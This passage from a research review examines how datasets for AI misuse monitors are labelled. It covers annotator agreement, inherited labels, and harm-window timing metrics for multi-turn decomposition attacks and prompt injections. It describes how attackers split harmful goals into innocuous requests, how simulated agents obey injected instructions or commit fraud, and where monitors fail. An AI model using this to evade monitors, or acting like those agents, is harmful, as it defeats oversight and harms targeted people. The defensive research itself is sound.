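| Llama Guard 3, without history | 47.6 | 28.4 | 68.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 68.5 |

WildGuard catches nearly all the attacks in the GPT-written set but misses most of those in the human-written one. Human red-teamers may be better at attacking, but the two sets also contain different harmless conversations, which determine the threshold. The model that wrote the harmless questions for the GPT-written set was told to ask clear, concise questions about one of ten general topics, such as travel or sport. Real users' conversations vary far more, so a monitor needs a more lenient threshold to leave 95% of them unflagged. The human-written set has only 89 harmless conversations, so its threshold depends on four or five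 of them.

Another result in the paper supports this explanation. One of Zhang and colleagues' scores measures only how far a message lies from the five most similar messages in a harmless collection, and uses no information about what is dangerous. Applied only to the user's messages, with 5% false alarms, this score could be set to stop about 79% of the GPT-written attacks in time, but only about 25% of the MHJ attacks. Attacks stand out much more among tidy questions about travel and sport than among the odd things that people actually type. Unusual messages are a legitimate reason for suspicion, but a benchmark with uniform controls makes them look like stronger evidence of an attack than they are.

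A different weakness of the human-written set is that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies in the attack conversations, while earlier chatbots wrote those in the WildChat conversations. A monitor trained on complete conversations from this set could learn to recognise Gemini's style and so appear to detect attacks. The four monitors in the table were trained on other data, so this can't explain their scores. But it could affect the distance score when it is computed on replies, because all of the score's harmless examples come from WildChat.

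Researchers can reduce the problem by having the same person or model write both classes. BSD does this only partly. The same small model split up the harmful and the harmless questions, but GPT-4.1 had rewritten only the harmful ones beforehand, and traces of its style may remain in the pieces. CSTM-Bench and AgentBoundary use the same generation process for both classes.

A simple way to check a dataset for shortcuts is to train a classifier on something that shouldn't reveal the label, such as message length or reply style. If its AUC is well above 0.5, the dataset contains a shortcut. Researchers can also test a monitor on a source that was absent from its training data. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with attack types, setting the threshold on some types and testing it on others. The monitor still stopped the promised share of attacks in most cases, but not all.

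### What the documentation has to state

The word "harmful" has a different meaning in each of these datasets:

| Dataset | What makes an item harmful | Who wrote the attacks | Who wrote the harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSD | A safety-trained model refused the parent question | A small model, from questions by GPT-4.1 | The same small model, from WMDP questions |
| MHJ | A red-teamer wrote it to attack a model | Human red-teamers | None included |
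| CSTM-Bench | The sessions together break the agent's written policy | A model, following a plan | The same kind of process |
| AgentBoundary | The facts of the scenario don't permit the action | A model, from existing harmful tasks | The same kind of process |
| *Conf-Guard*'s model-written sets | The model that wrote the message or reply marked it so | Gemini or GPT models | Models from the same families |

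Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the evaluation covers the relevant threats and that a proxy task properly represents the real one. They say developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. Their argument is about evaluations of AI models, but it also applies to labels. BSD uses refusal as a proxy for harm, agreement among three models as a proxy for a correct answer, and a weak model as a proxy for an unskilled attacker. Brown and colleagues state all three assumptions, so readers can decide which to accept.

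Documentation for inherited labels should state, above all, where the label started and how far down it was passed. Users need to know whether anyone judged the individual messages or whether the messages inherited their labels from a goal, a plan or an instruction to the writer. Otherwise, a developer may train a message-level monitor on labels that make sense only for the whole conversation. If a model was used to decide what was harmful, the documentation should name the version and the date, since a newer version may refuse different things. If a policy was used, it should include the policy's text, as CSTM-Bench's documentation does.

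The documentation should also identify who or what wrote each part of the conversation, including the replies, for harmful and harmless items alike, so that others can check for the shortcuts described above. It should report false alarms separately for each kind of control and give the number of items, so that readers don't take 0 of 14 as proof that the rate is zero. If people checked the labels, it should report how many items they saw, whether they saw the proposed label before judging, and what happened to the items they rejected. Azarafrooz's remark about the four discarded patterns is a useful warning that such mistakes are common when building similar controls.

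Azarafrooz also explains that a CSTM-Bench score can show how many of the benchmark's attacks a type of monitor detected before they did damage, and its false-positive rates on the two classes of control. The score doesn't support any claim about detection rates in real traffic. The paper lists the assumptions that could be wrong, the first being that the seven policies are precise enough to settle every label.

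Good documentation matters most when the data stay private. Anyone can download CSTM-Bench, check a doubtful scenario against the policy and relabel it. Someone without access to BSD has only Brown and colleagues' account of how they made it, so an error such as the mismatch between 4,800 and 7,500 candidates is harder to resolve. Researchers who restrict a dataset could still let a few outside specialists label a sample independently and publish how often the specialists agreed with the original labels, without releasing the questions.

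## How do people judge whole conversations, and how often do they agree?

Researchers can ask people to judge finished conversations instead of relying on inherited labels. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in more detail than most papers. It studies AI tutors for mathematics, physics and chemistry. A tutor that gives the answer whenever a student gets stuck harms learning by doing the student's thinking. The stakes are lower than with misuse, but the annotators had a similar problem, because a request for help can be reasonable by itself and still be part of a harmful pattern.

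### How an annotation task works

A language model wrote the student's side of each conversation so as to lead the tutor towards one of 11 kinds of harm. Annotators then saw the dialogue, the kind of harm it was supposed to contain, and a definition of that harm. They used a rubric to judge whether the student's behaviour really pushed the tutor towards that harm, whether another category fitted better, and whether a tutor who went along with the student would be failing the student in a way that mattered. They answered "aligned", "misaligned" or "borderline", and had to write a reason unless they chose "aligned".

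Before the real task, annotators read the guidelines and studied three worked examples for each kind of harm: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. They then labelled a practice set alone and discussed their disagreements as a group. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of the practice items and get eight out of ten right on a separate test. Nine of the 33 crowd workers failed that test. Anyone who consistently interpreted the rubric differently from the researchers would probably have failed, so agreement among those who passed partly reflects how they were selected.

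Three groups did the labelling. Six undergraduates checked that the science was sound and the questions realistic. Three doctoral students with teaching experience judged the harm, and 24 crowd workers with science degrees judged it again using simpler definitions. Annotators first worked independently, because labels agreed through discussion would not show how clear the task was.

The last step is adjudication, which turns several labels into one. The undergraduates and doctoral students discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher settled any that remained. For the crowd workers, the final label was the one that at least two of the three chose. In 4.2% of cases all three gave different answers, and the senior researcher decided those too.

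### Why raw agreement can mislead

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, *p*ₒ. Cohen's kappa compares this with *p*ₑ, the agreement they would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "unsafe" labels but handed them out at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

If both annotators call a share *u* of the conversations unsafe, *p*ₑ = *u*² + (1 − *u*)². Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 conversations. If both call half of them unsafe, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If both call only 10% unsafe, *p*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11, which means they agree less often than chance would predict.

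| | Both call half unsafe | Both call 10% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "unsafe" | 40 | 0 |
| Only one says "unsafe" | 20 | 20 |
| Both say "safe" | 40 | 80 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | −0.11 |

The counts show that the negative figure reflects real disagreement rather than a quirk of the formula. If two annotators each flag ten conversations and disagree about 20, they have flagged none of the same conversations. A researcher looking for examples of harm would have 20 candidates, each with one vote for and one against.

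In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) automatically generated test scenarios for AI agents and asked two annotators to rate 160 of them. Their pass or fail decisions matched on 147 scenarios, or 91.9%. But the annotators gave only 13 fails between them and disagreed on 13 scenarios, so they never failed the same one, and kappa must be zero or slightly below. The scenarios may well be good, since both annotators passed nearly all of them, but the check can't show that two people would recognise the same faults.

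Some researchers prefer a measure that ignores how common each label is. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged 1,050 prompt-response pairs and agreed on 92.6% of them, for a kappa of 0.66. A version that assumes both labels are equally likely by chance, 2*p*ₒ − 1, gives 0.85, and the paper recommends a coefficient of this type because harmful pairs were rare. However, this version would give 0.6 for both columns of the table above, even though the annotators in one column never labelled the same conversation unsafe, so kappa is better for detecting such disagreement when harm is rare.

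One of the two annotators marked 161 pairs harmful and the other marked 103. Together with the agreement rate, these counts imply that both marked the same 93 pairs harmful. The first annotator therefore flagged 68 pairs that the second did not, while the second flagged only ten that the first did not. Most of their disagreement came from the first annotator having a lower threshold, which can't be seen from either coefficient.

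### How often annotators agree

Hazra and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same idea to larger groups of annotators. The table gives the range across the three school subjects.

| Annotators | Single exchanges | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, checking the science | 0.81–0.85 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Doctoral students, judging the harm | 0.73–0.78 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Crowd workers, judging the harm | 0.68–0.73 | 0.64–0.67 |

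Hazra and colleagues report that annotators agreed less on conversations than on single exchanges in every group and every subject, by 0.05 on average. They suggest this is because it's often unclear when the risk appears, and whether the early messages are part of it or ordinary requests for help. That is plausible, though they didn't test it. Conversations also took longer to label, about six minutes compared with two and a half for a single exchange, so tired or hurried annotators had more chances to miss something.

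The drop is smaller than one might expect, perhaps because of how these conversations end. In the paper's example, a student starts by asking for an explanation and finishes by telling the tutor to solve the whole problem. An annotator who is unsure about the first message can use the last one to decide. Also, only one doctoral student was the main annotator for each subject, and a colleague repeated 30% of the work, so the doctoral students' figures are based on fewer items.

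Studies of AI agents suggest that agreement depends heavily on how specific the question is. In a second check, Jia and colleagues gave 160 complete trajectories to two pairs of annotators. Each annotator saw the task, the category of risk and a short statement of what the agent was allowed to do, and decided whether the agent had stayed within those limits. The pairs agreed on 128 trajectories (80%). The researchers don't report a kappa. It would be about 0.6 if the annotators called about 47% of the trajectories unsafe, the average across the full benchmark, but lower if unsafe trajectories were rarer in the sample.

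Agreement was much higher in *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where two annotators gave the same label to 210 of 216 trajectories, or 97.2%. Each test case had its own written criterion, and annotators only had to check the record against it. In one case, a user asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads", and the criterion requires the agent to notice before booking that nobody has said who these people are. The agents and tasks also differed from those of Jia and colleagues, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap between 80% and 97%.

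A comparison within one study avoids that difficulty. In *AURA-EVAL*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut agents' trajectories off at a critical moment, had a model continue them, and asked three people to label each continuation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.759 for whether the resulting action was safe, but 0.512 for how far the model's written reasoning had recognised the risk. The recognition question had four answers, ranging from no recognition to spelling out the consequences, and annotators had to separate a risk the model merely mentioned from one it treated as a concern. Krippendorff suggests a minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions, and Shang and colleagues don't base their main claims on the recognition labels.

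They deliberately included items on which their automatic judges had disagreed, so people might agree more often on typical items. Even so, the difference between the two questions is discouraging for anyone who wants to label intent. Labellers can check the record to see whether an agent deleted the wrong file, but they have to guess from the text whether a user was planning something, much as they have to guess whether a model had really grasped a risk.

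People may also agree about the harm but disagree about how it happened. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, asked three annotators to classify 50 unsafe agent trajectories and compared their answers with the benchmark's final labels, rather than with one another. The annotators matched the final label 84.7% of the time for the type of harm and equally often for the source of the risk, but only 67.3% of the time for the "failure mode", meaning what the agent did wrong. They had to pick one main failure mode from a list of 14, some of them close in meaning, even if the agent had made two mistakes. All 50 trajectories were unsafe, so the exercise didn't test whether people agree that something harmful happened.

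Agreement is highest when there is one bad message to find. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) took safe spoken dialogues of three to ten turns and replaced one turn with an unsafe one, such as a threat or an insult. Five people listened to 160 dialogues without knowing which were altered or where. Their verdicts agreed with the intended labels at an average kappa of 0.84 and with each other at an alpha of 0.85. They caught 90% of the unsafe dialogues at the mildest of five severity levels and all of them from the third level up.

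But they also called 15.3% of the untouched dialogues unsafe. Ivry and Watanabe suspect that the procedure made people over-interpret harmless speech, which seems likely, since 100 of the 160 dialogues were unsafe. If the raters kept the same error rates on traffic where 1% of dialogues were unsafe, only about 6% of the dialogues that a rater marked unsafe would actually be unsafe. People who label real traffic therefore face the same base-rate problem as monitors.

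Few of the conversations in these studies are harmful only as a whole. Ivry and Watanabe's contain exactly one unsafe turn. The tutoring conversations escalate until the student demands the answer, and the agent studies are mostly about whether the agent took some unsafe action. The exception is LPS-Bench, where one of the nine risk categories covers decomposition attacks. If the categories were equally represented among the 216 trajectories, 24 were decomposition attacks, but agreement on them isn't reported separately. Even if all six disagreements were among them, the annotators would have agreed on 75% of them. But the annotators also had criteria written for each case by someone who knew what the user was trying to do. None of these studies measures how well people agree about a decomposition attack when they have only the conversation.

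### What annotators know about the goal

Some researchers tell annotators the attacker's objective from the start. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* when they built STREAM, a monitor for multi-turn attacks. They collected 2,177 dialogues produced by known attack methods, and human raters decided whether each turn showed an intent to attack. If it did, the raters chose from 37 categories of malicious behaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 10. The researchers don't report how often raters agreed.

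Raters can settle most of the ambiguous turns if they know the objective. In the office example, a rater who has read "this user wants to find out about the surprise party" will mark the question about Friday's catering as part of the attack, while a rater who hasn't will see only a question about lunch. Telling raters the objective also makes them more consistent, because they no longer have to guess. *CoBia* (2025), a study of social bias in language models, showed annotators the specific biased opinion that each conversation was meant to draw out, in order to reduce the influence of their personal beliefs.

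A monitor gets no such briefing. Kuo and colleagues gave the dialogues and the human labels to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote a safety rationale for each turn. They then trained a small model to produce the rationale and a warning from the dialogue alone. As with inherited labels, a human label may rest on something that isn't in the text, but Claude still has to write a rationale for it.

It is hard to tell how much this matters for STREAM. The purpose of the attacks it was trained on usually becomes clear eventually, so the briefing probably changed the labels of early turns more than late ones. The monitor also outperformed the others tested, cutting the average success rate of three attack methods against GPT-4.1 from 83% to 41%, while the next best monitor cut it to 66%.

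Kuo and colleagues checked for side effects with exam questions in mathematics and other academic subjects, which look nothing like an attack. Even on these questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy on one of the two exams fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with STREAM attached. The monitor also had instructions to raise an alert when in doubt. A fairer test would use benign controls that resemble the early part of an attack.

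*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of how people come to trust automated systems, summarises two psychological biases that a briefing might cause. Hindsight bias is the tendency to rate an outcome as more likely after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. A rater who knows that a conversation was an attack could easily overestimate how suspicious its first message would have looked to someone who didn't know.

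In the standard hindsight experiment, participants estimate how likely various outcomes are, learn what happened and then estimate again. This would be simple to adapt by having raters label a conversation, learn the user's goal and label it again. The share of labels that changed would show how much the labels depend on knowledge that no monitor has. This comparison seems to be missing from the published work on multi-turn attacks.

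Related experiments suggest that the effect could be large. Shang and colleagues cite CASE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, as evidence that contextual information can substantially change safety judgements. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators who received a suggested label agreed more with one another than those who didn't. They were also more accurate, and they rejected roughly three in ten suggestions, so they weren't just accepting every label. A good suggestion can help, but two people who see the same suggestion will agree more often for that reason alone, whether or not it's right.

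This affects how to read several of the figures above. Hazra and colleagues' annotators saw the intended harm before they judged it. Before ATBench was published, five members of the research team checked the existing labels on all 1,000 trajectories and changed only five verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe". They also made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels, spread over 129 trajectories, so they were evidently reading with some care rather than approving the labels automatically.

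Whether annotators should know the user's goal depends on what the label is for. If a provider wants to record which accounts took part in a fraud, annotators should be told the goal, because it is the most important fact about the case. If the label is meant to teach a monitor what it could have noticed by the third message, annotators should see only the first three messages. A dataset could contain both labels if annotators learned the goal only after giving the first one. Conversations whose label then changed from "harmless" to "harmful" would form a useful category, because they are real attacks that a monitor can't fairly be expected to catch from the text.

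### One verdict or every vote

Adjudication gives each conversation one label and usually discards the votes behind it. DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that Google researchers published in 2023, instead keeps each person's ratings. Dozens of people from varied backgrounds rated each conversation. The idea was that people can reasonably differ about what is safe, and that a single label hides who disagreed.

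There is a good case for the single verdict, because a safeguard has to block a request or let it through, and someone has to decide which is correct before anyone can measure recall. Some disagreements are also just mistakes, such as when one annotator overlooks a message halfway through. In Hazra and colleagues' data, 57 items passed the check for sound science and then failed the check for harm. The senior researcher removed 21 after finding that they didn't contain the intended harm, and the other 36 stayed in with a note that they fitted more than one category. Publishing 57 split votes instead would have left every user of the dataset to resolve them again.

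The rule for combining votes into a verdict matters a lot, though, especially if the harm is hard to see. Suppose five annotators read a decomposition attack without knowing its goal, and each has a 30% chance of noticing how the requests fit together. Suppose also that each wrongly flags 15.3% of harmless conversations, as Ivry and Watanabe's raters did, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for the label "harmful" | Attacks labelled harmful | Harmless conversations labelled harmful |
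|---|---|---|
| At least one of five annotators flags it | 83% | 56% |
| At least three of five flag it | 16% | 3% |

A majority vote misses most of the attacks because the people who spot one are usually outnumbered. Labelling a conversation harmful when even one person flags it catches most of the attacks, but also mislabels more than half of the harmless conversations. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) uses this single-flag rule for conversations with people who may be in danger, where someone could die if a warning is missed. The false labels would do more damage in training a misuse monitor.

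Discussion could do better than either rule. Few people notice unprompted that the food and the directors together reveal the party, but anyone can check the connection once a colleague points it out. An annotator who explains it can persuade the other four. But a persuasive annotator can also convince the others that two unrelated questions are part of a plot, so it makes sense to record the votes from before the discussion as well as the result.

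The original votes are also useful in training. If two of five annotators flag a conversation, majority voting labels it harmless, and a monitor trained on that label learns to give it a score near 0. A monitor trained on the votes learns a score nearer 0.4, and a developer can decide later whether 0.4 is enough to justify a closer look. Votes listed by annotator also show whether a disagreement came from one person's low threshold, as with the 68 pairs against ten, or from a borderline item, as when the students in Ferrao and colleagues' study typically differed by one step on a four-point scale.

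A share of votes is not a probability of misuse, however, because the annotators are all missing the same information about the user. Hazra and colleagues gave their crowd workers an "unsure" option, which at least lets people say that the text doesn't settle the question.

Five votes are also a crude measure of opinion. If 40% of all potential annotators would flag a conversation, there is an 8% chance that none of the five will. Larger panels are more reliable but take more time. At six minutes each, 100 annotators would need a combined ten hours to label one conversation, and an account history would take far longer. In virology or computer security, there may not be 100 qualified people to ask. A few specialists who write down their reasons would probably be more useful there than a large crowd, provided the dataset keeps their separate answers.

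An easier option is to drop disputed items. Chen and colleagues left out their six disputed trajectories when they tested their automatic evaluator against human judgement. Dropping six out of 216 hardly matters. In a dataset of decomposition attacks, where disagreement may be common, the same practice would remove many of the conversations the dataset was meant to contain.

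## At what point does a conversation become harmful?

One label for a whole conversation doesn't show when the harm happened. A monitor gets the same credit for flagging a harmful conversation at the first message, which may contain no evidence of harm, as at the last, which may come after the damage. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) measured how often monitors for AI agents flag too late. The moderation model Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of unsafe trajectories at some point, but only 24.4% by the last step at which stopping the agent would have prevented the harm. For 12 of the 14 monitors, though, the two figures differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. With decomposition attacks, flagging too early seems to be the more common problem.

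### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, designed their benchmark to measure timing. It contains about 6,200 simulated trajectories, in which an AI agent exchanges messages with a user and with its tools:

| Part of the benchmark | Trajectories | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition attacks | 582 | The user splits up a harmful goal and the agent carries out the requests |
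| Mixed decomposition attacks | 582 | The same, with unrelated harmless requests in between |
| Harmless tasks | 583 | The agent completes an ordinary task with several steps |
| Refusal controls | 1,644 | The trajectory begins like an attack and ends when the agent refuses |
| Prompt injections | 2,828 | A tool result contains a malicious instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947 |

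The split-up requests come from an existing dataset, DecomposedHarm. For each harmful goal, it lists three to thirteen user requests in order and marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable. The dataset has no replies, so Pramod and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to write the agent's messages and invent the tool results, without running any tools.

They look for the harm in the agent's messages, because a request does no damage until the agent acts on it. Each harmful trajectory has three onsets. The evidence onset, *E*, is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. The goal onset, *O*, is the first in which it commits to the user's overall goal. The execution onset, *O*ₑₓₑ꜀, is the first tool call at or after *O*, which normally completes the goal. The harm window runs from the first of these to the last:

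*W* = [*E*, *O*ₑₓₑ꜀].

The interval metric measures the share of harmful trajectories in which a monitor's first flag falls inside the window. The monitor may flag at most 10% of the harmless tasks.

The paper's running example is a mixed decomposition attack with 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71:

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up public information about a company | Too early |
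| 14 | Drafts a deceptive email to the company's staff | Too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email (*E*) | In time |
| 51 | Logs in as an employee with a stolen password | In time |
| 67 | Commits to sending the company's financial data to the attacker (*O*) | In time |
| 68 | Sends the data (*O*ₑₓₑ꜀) | In time |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

The window doesn't start at message 14 because a draft that nobody receives hasn't harmed anyone. Even message 25 is a debatable starting point, since that message begins with a plan to look up addresses and the agent sends nothing until message 32.

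A flag at message 67 gets as much credit as one at message 25, although by message 67 the agent has deceived the staff, collected their passwords and broken into an account. A flag therefore counts as "in time" if it comes early enough to stop the last step. This matters most in long windows. The window in the example covers 44 messages, while the median is 10 for decomposition attacks and 2 for prompt injections, where the agent usually obeys the instruction at once.

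### Good detection, poor timing

The table shows how four monitors, all running on Gemma 4, performed on both kinds of decomposition attack. All figures except AUC are percentages of harmful trajectories. The third column uses whichever threshold gave the best timing within the 10% limit. For the last two columns, the researchers set the threshold beforehand on a separate tenth of the harmless tasks.

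| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | In time, best threshold | In time, preset threshold | Too early, preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 96 | 17 | 4 | 89 |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94 | 43 | 21 | 74 |
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78 | 33 | 33 | 44 |
| Suspicious quotations that another call picked out | 0.95 | 93 | 50 | 38 | 52 |

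The monitor with the highest AUC has the worst timing. AUC here depends only on a monitor's highest score anywhere in a trajectory, so a monitor can separate attacks from harmless tasks almost perfectly and still raise the alarm at the wrong moment. The monitor that judges quotations placed its first flag in the window in at most half of the attacks. Running the monitors on another model, Qwen3.6, raised the best result only to 54%.

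Those results also somewhat overstate how well the monitors would work in practice, because a provider can't choose its threshold after learning where the windows are. With preset thresholds, the best monitor in the table flagged 38% of attacks at the right time. Almost all its other flags were too early. For each of the four monitors, at most 2% of first flags came too late.

Part of the problem is the convention that the window always opens on an agent message. The monitor that judges the whole conversation also scores the user's messages, and it often flags the request that the agent is about to carry out. That flag comes one message before the window opens, so it gets no credit, even though blocking the request would prevent the harm. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the monitor's scores for agent messages, its best result rose from 17% to 41%. Other early flags also fell fairly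 close to the window. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the best monitor's result from 50% to 63%, and 16 messages sooner raised it to 86%.

### Is an early flag an error or foresight?

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came more than one message before the evidence onset to find out what the monitors were reacting to. In 18 cases the agent was preparing for the harm, for example by drafting a forged document or gathering public information about a private person. In two the agent was already doing something harmful and the label was a few messages late. One flag had no basis in the conversation. The researchers conclude that the timing scores make the monitors look worse than they are.

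The sample is small, and the judges all knew that the trajectories came from attacks, so hindsight bias may have affected their judgements. An early flag is evidence of foresight only if conversations that begin similarly turn out to be harmful much more often than others.

The limit on false alarms only partly tests this, because few of the benchmark's ordinary tasks are likely to involve drafting a deceptive email. A better test would include benign controls that do, such as a security team's staff training exercise. Gu and colleagues made such controls for their training data by pairing each new unsafe trajectory with a safe one that has the same goal and beginning but differs in a single detail, such as who receives a file. Stopping before that detail appears is therefore either right for both trajectories or wrong for both.

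Whether a flag is premature also depends on what it triggers. Ending the conversation at message 14 of the running example would be drastic, but asking what the email is for would cost an honest user only a moment. Gu and colleagues therefore train their monitor to choose between letting the agent continue, asking for clarification and stopping it. They mark the first agent action that reveals a risk (the signal), the first that breaks the rules (the boundary) and the last at which stopping still prevents the harm. Their rewards change between these points:

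| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Preparation can count as the signal. If the draft at message 14 counts, a monitor that asked about it would get full credit under Gu and colleagues' scoring but none under the interval metric. Their evaluation is less consistent, because it counts any intervention two or more steps before the last preventable step as early, even where the training rewarded a question. By that measure, the smaller of their two monitors was on time for 59.1% of unsafe trajectories and early for 19.5%.

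*TRACE* scores each message on its five-level scale rather than choosing a single point where harm begins. A conversation can reach the top level through accumulated evidence alone. A provider could respond differently at each level, but its labellers would then have to agree on several boundaries instead of one.

### When the agent refuses

An early flag may also interrupt a conversation in which the agent was about to refuse and no harm would have followed. Pramod and colleagues tested this with refusal controls. They made three copies of 548 of the attacks, each identical to the original until the agent refuses to continue. The agent refuses at the evidence onset in one copy, at the goal onset in another, and somewhere in between in the third.

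If the agent refuses at the evidence onset, it has done nothing harmful, so any flag is a false alarm under the paper's definition. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these refusal controls, at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless tasks. Nearly all these flags came before the refusal, in text that the control shares with the original attack. The same flag on the same message could therefore count as foresight if the agent went on to comply, or as a false alarm if it refused.

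The monitor that judges the intent of the whole conversation flagged 82% to 99% of the controls on nine of the ten models. It usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. Pramod and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand refusals. But when an agent refuses because the requests look like preparation for fraud, its message is reasonable evidence that the user is planning fraud. This monitor was instructed to judge how malicious the tasks were overall, and the agent's refusal didn't make the user's plan less malicious.

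The percentages are approximate because the researchers built the controls before they revised their onset labels. Only 212 of the 548 attacks kept the same evidence onset. It moved in 294, typically three messages later, and the other 42 have no harmful action under the revised labels. In many controls, the agent therefore refuses during what is now labelled preparation. In others, it has already done something harmful, so a flag would be correct.

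### Does a refused attempt count as harmful?

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label a conversation a jailbreak if the user attempted one, and others only if the model produced forbidden content. Combining the two kinds without relabelling them gives a monitor contradictory training examples. STREAM's turn labels mark the user's intent to attack. For Gu and colleagues, a malicious request doesn't by itself make a trajectory unsafe if the agent refused it.

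Either choice can be right, depending on what the label is for. Suppose the office assistant grows suspicious and won't say whether the directors are coming in on Friday. The party stays a surprise, so someone counting the assistant's failures should label the conversation harmless. But someone deciding whether to monitor the user should label it harmful, because the user tried to find out about the party and may try again.

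Pramod and colleagues point out that flagging a refusal control prevents nothing, since the agent was about to refuse anyway, and takes reviewers' time away from real attacks. This is true within a single conversation, but a user who is refused can open a new one and split the goal up differently. A record of the first attempt would help a monitor that reads account histories.

In a prompt injection the user is innocent, so a label about the user would miss the harm. Every injection trajectory contains a malicious instruction, but the agent obeys it in only some of them. The monitor that scores the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.52 on these trajectories, close to guessing, while the one that scores the agent's latest action reached 0.99. A dataset that covers both threats should record separately whether anyone attempted misuse and whether the agent carried it out. A refusal control would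 then be labelled as an attempt without a harmful outcome.

### How reliable are the onset labels?

Claude Opus 5, not a human annotator, labelled the evidence onset in each harmful trajectory. It read the trajectory with the user's goal removed and chose the first message announcing an action that would itself cause damage, unauthorised access or some other irreversible harm. Its instructions excluded public research and unsent drafts. Hiding the goal was sensible, but the model still read each trajectory to the end, so it had hindsight that no monitor has.

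A second instance of the same model also labelled 40 of the trajectories and chose the same message in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, chose the same message in only 27 of the 40 (67.5%). With so few trajectories, the true rate could be from about 52% to 80%. The higher agreement between two copies of one model may just reflect shared tendencies. Most disagreements between the two companies' models were about whether an action was harmful, rather than where it happened. More precise instructions on choosing a message would therefore help less than a clearer definition of harm.

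Pramod and colleagues took the goal onset from the seed data, and they estimate that in about 17% of trajectories it marks a repeat of the damaging action instead of the first occurrence. The window closes too late in those cases, but there are so few late flags that this can't change the results much.

Gemma 4 also had access to the user's goal when it wrote the agent's messages, and the agent sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked. A real agent wouldn't have this information, so its actions might reveal less. The researchers rewrote 50 attacks without giving Gemma the goal, and the monitor they tested flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 of the originals. This suggests that access to the goal made little difference to how many attacks that monitor caught, but it doesn't show that the onsets would fall in the same places in real attacks.

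### Human labels on visible actions

People can agree closely on where harm begins when the harm is easy to see. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Sentinel*, collected 204 trajectories of agents operating Android phones, half of them unsafe, and had people mark the first unsafe step. Two annotators independently labelled a random fifth of the set. They agreed on whether a trajectory was safe with a kappa of 0.78, and their choices of the first unsafe step differed by 0.41 steps on average.

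An unsafe step on a phone is often a visible event, such as deleting the wrong file or installing malicious software. Most of the phone trajectories have only 5 to 12 steps, so they have fewer places to disagree about than the decomposition attacks, which average 30 messages or more. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reports similar agreement among three people who labelled individual actions of computer-using agents, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. An average error in steps and a percentage of exact matches aren't directly comparable, but people seem likely to agree less about where a decomposition attack starts than about these actions.

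Sun and colleagues score timing differently from Pramod and colleagues. A monitor gets full marks for flagging exactly the first unsafe step and loses a third of a mark for each step it is early or late. If that unsafe step deletes a file, a flag one step early scores the same as a flag one step late, although only the early flag could save the file. The best monitor scored 31.4 out of 100, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 50, because the formula also gives full marks for every safe trajectory left unflagged. A timing score is easier to interpret if it covers only harmful trajectories and false alarms are reported separately, as in the Oxford benchmark.

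The phone trajectories had also been selected in a way that favours agreement. Annotators first removed those that were incomplete, contained personal information or had no clearly definable unsafe behaviour, and kept only about 18%. Other researchers also leave unclear cases out of their timing scores. *DreamGuard* (2026) had two people review onsets proposed by a model, and excludes trajectories whose record doesn't support a reliable boundary. Pramod and colleagues exclude 105 of their 1,164 harmful trajectories because Claude found no concretely harmful action in them.

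Those 105 are probably the closest in the benchmark to an attack in which no message looks harmful, but the timing results don't cover them. The joint-content definition could still give them an onset, which would be the request that makes the set sufficient for the goal. In the office example, that is the question about the directors. A labeller has to know the goal to find this request, and it often comes too late to be much use as a warning. It is the user's last request in 479 of the 582 harmful seeds.

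## Can language models supply the labels, in tests and in real traffic?

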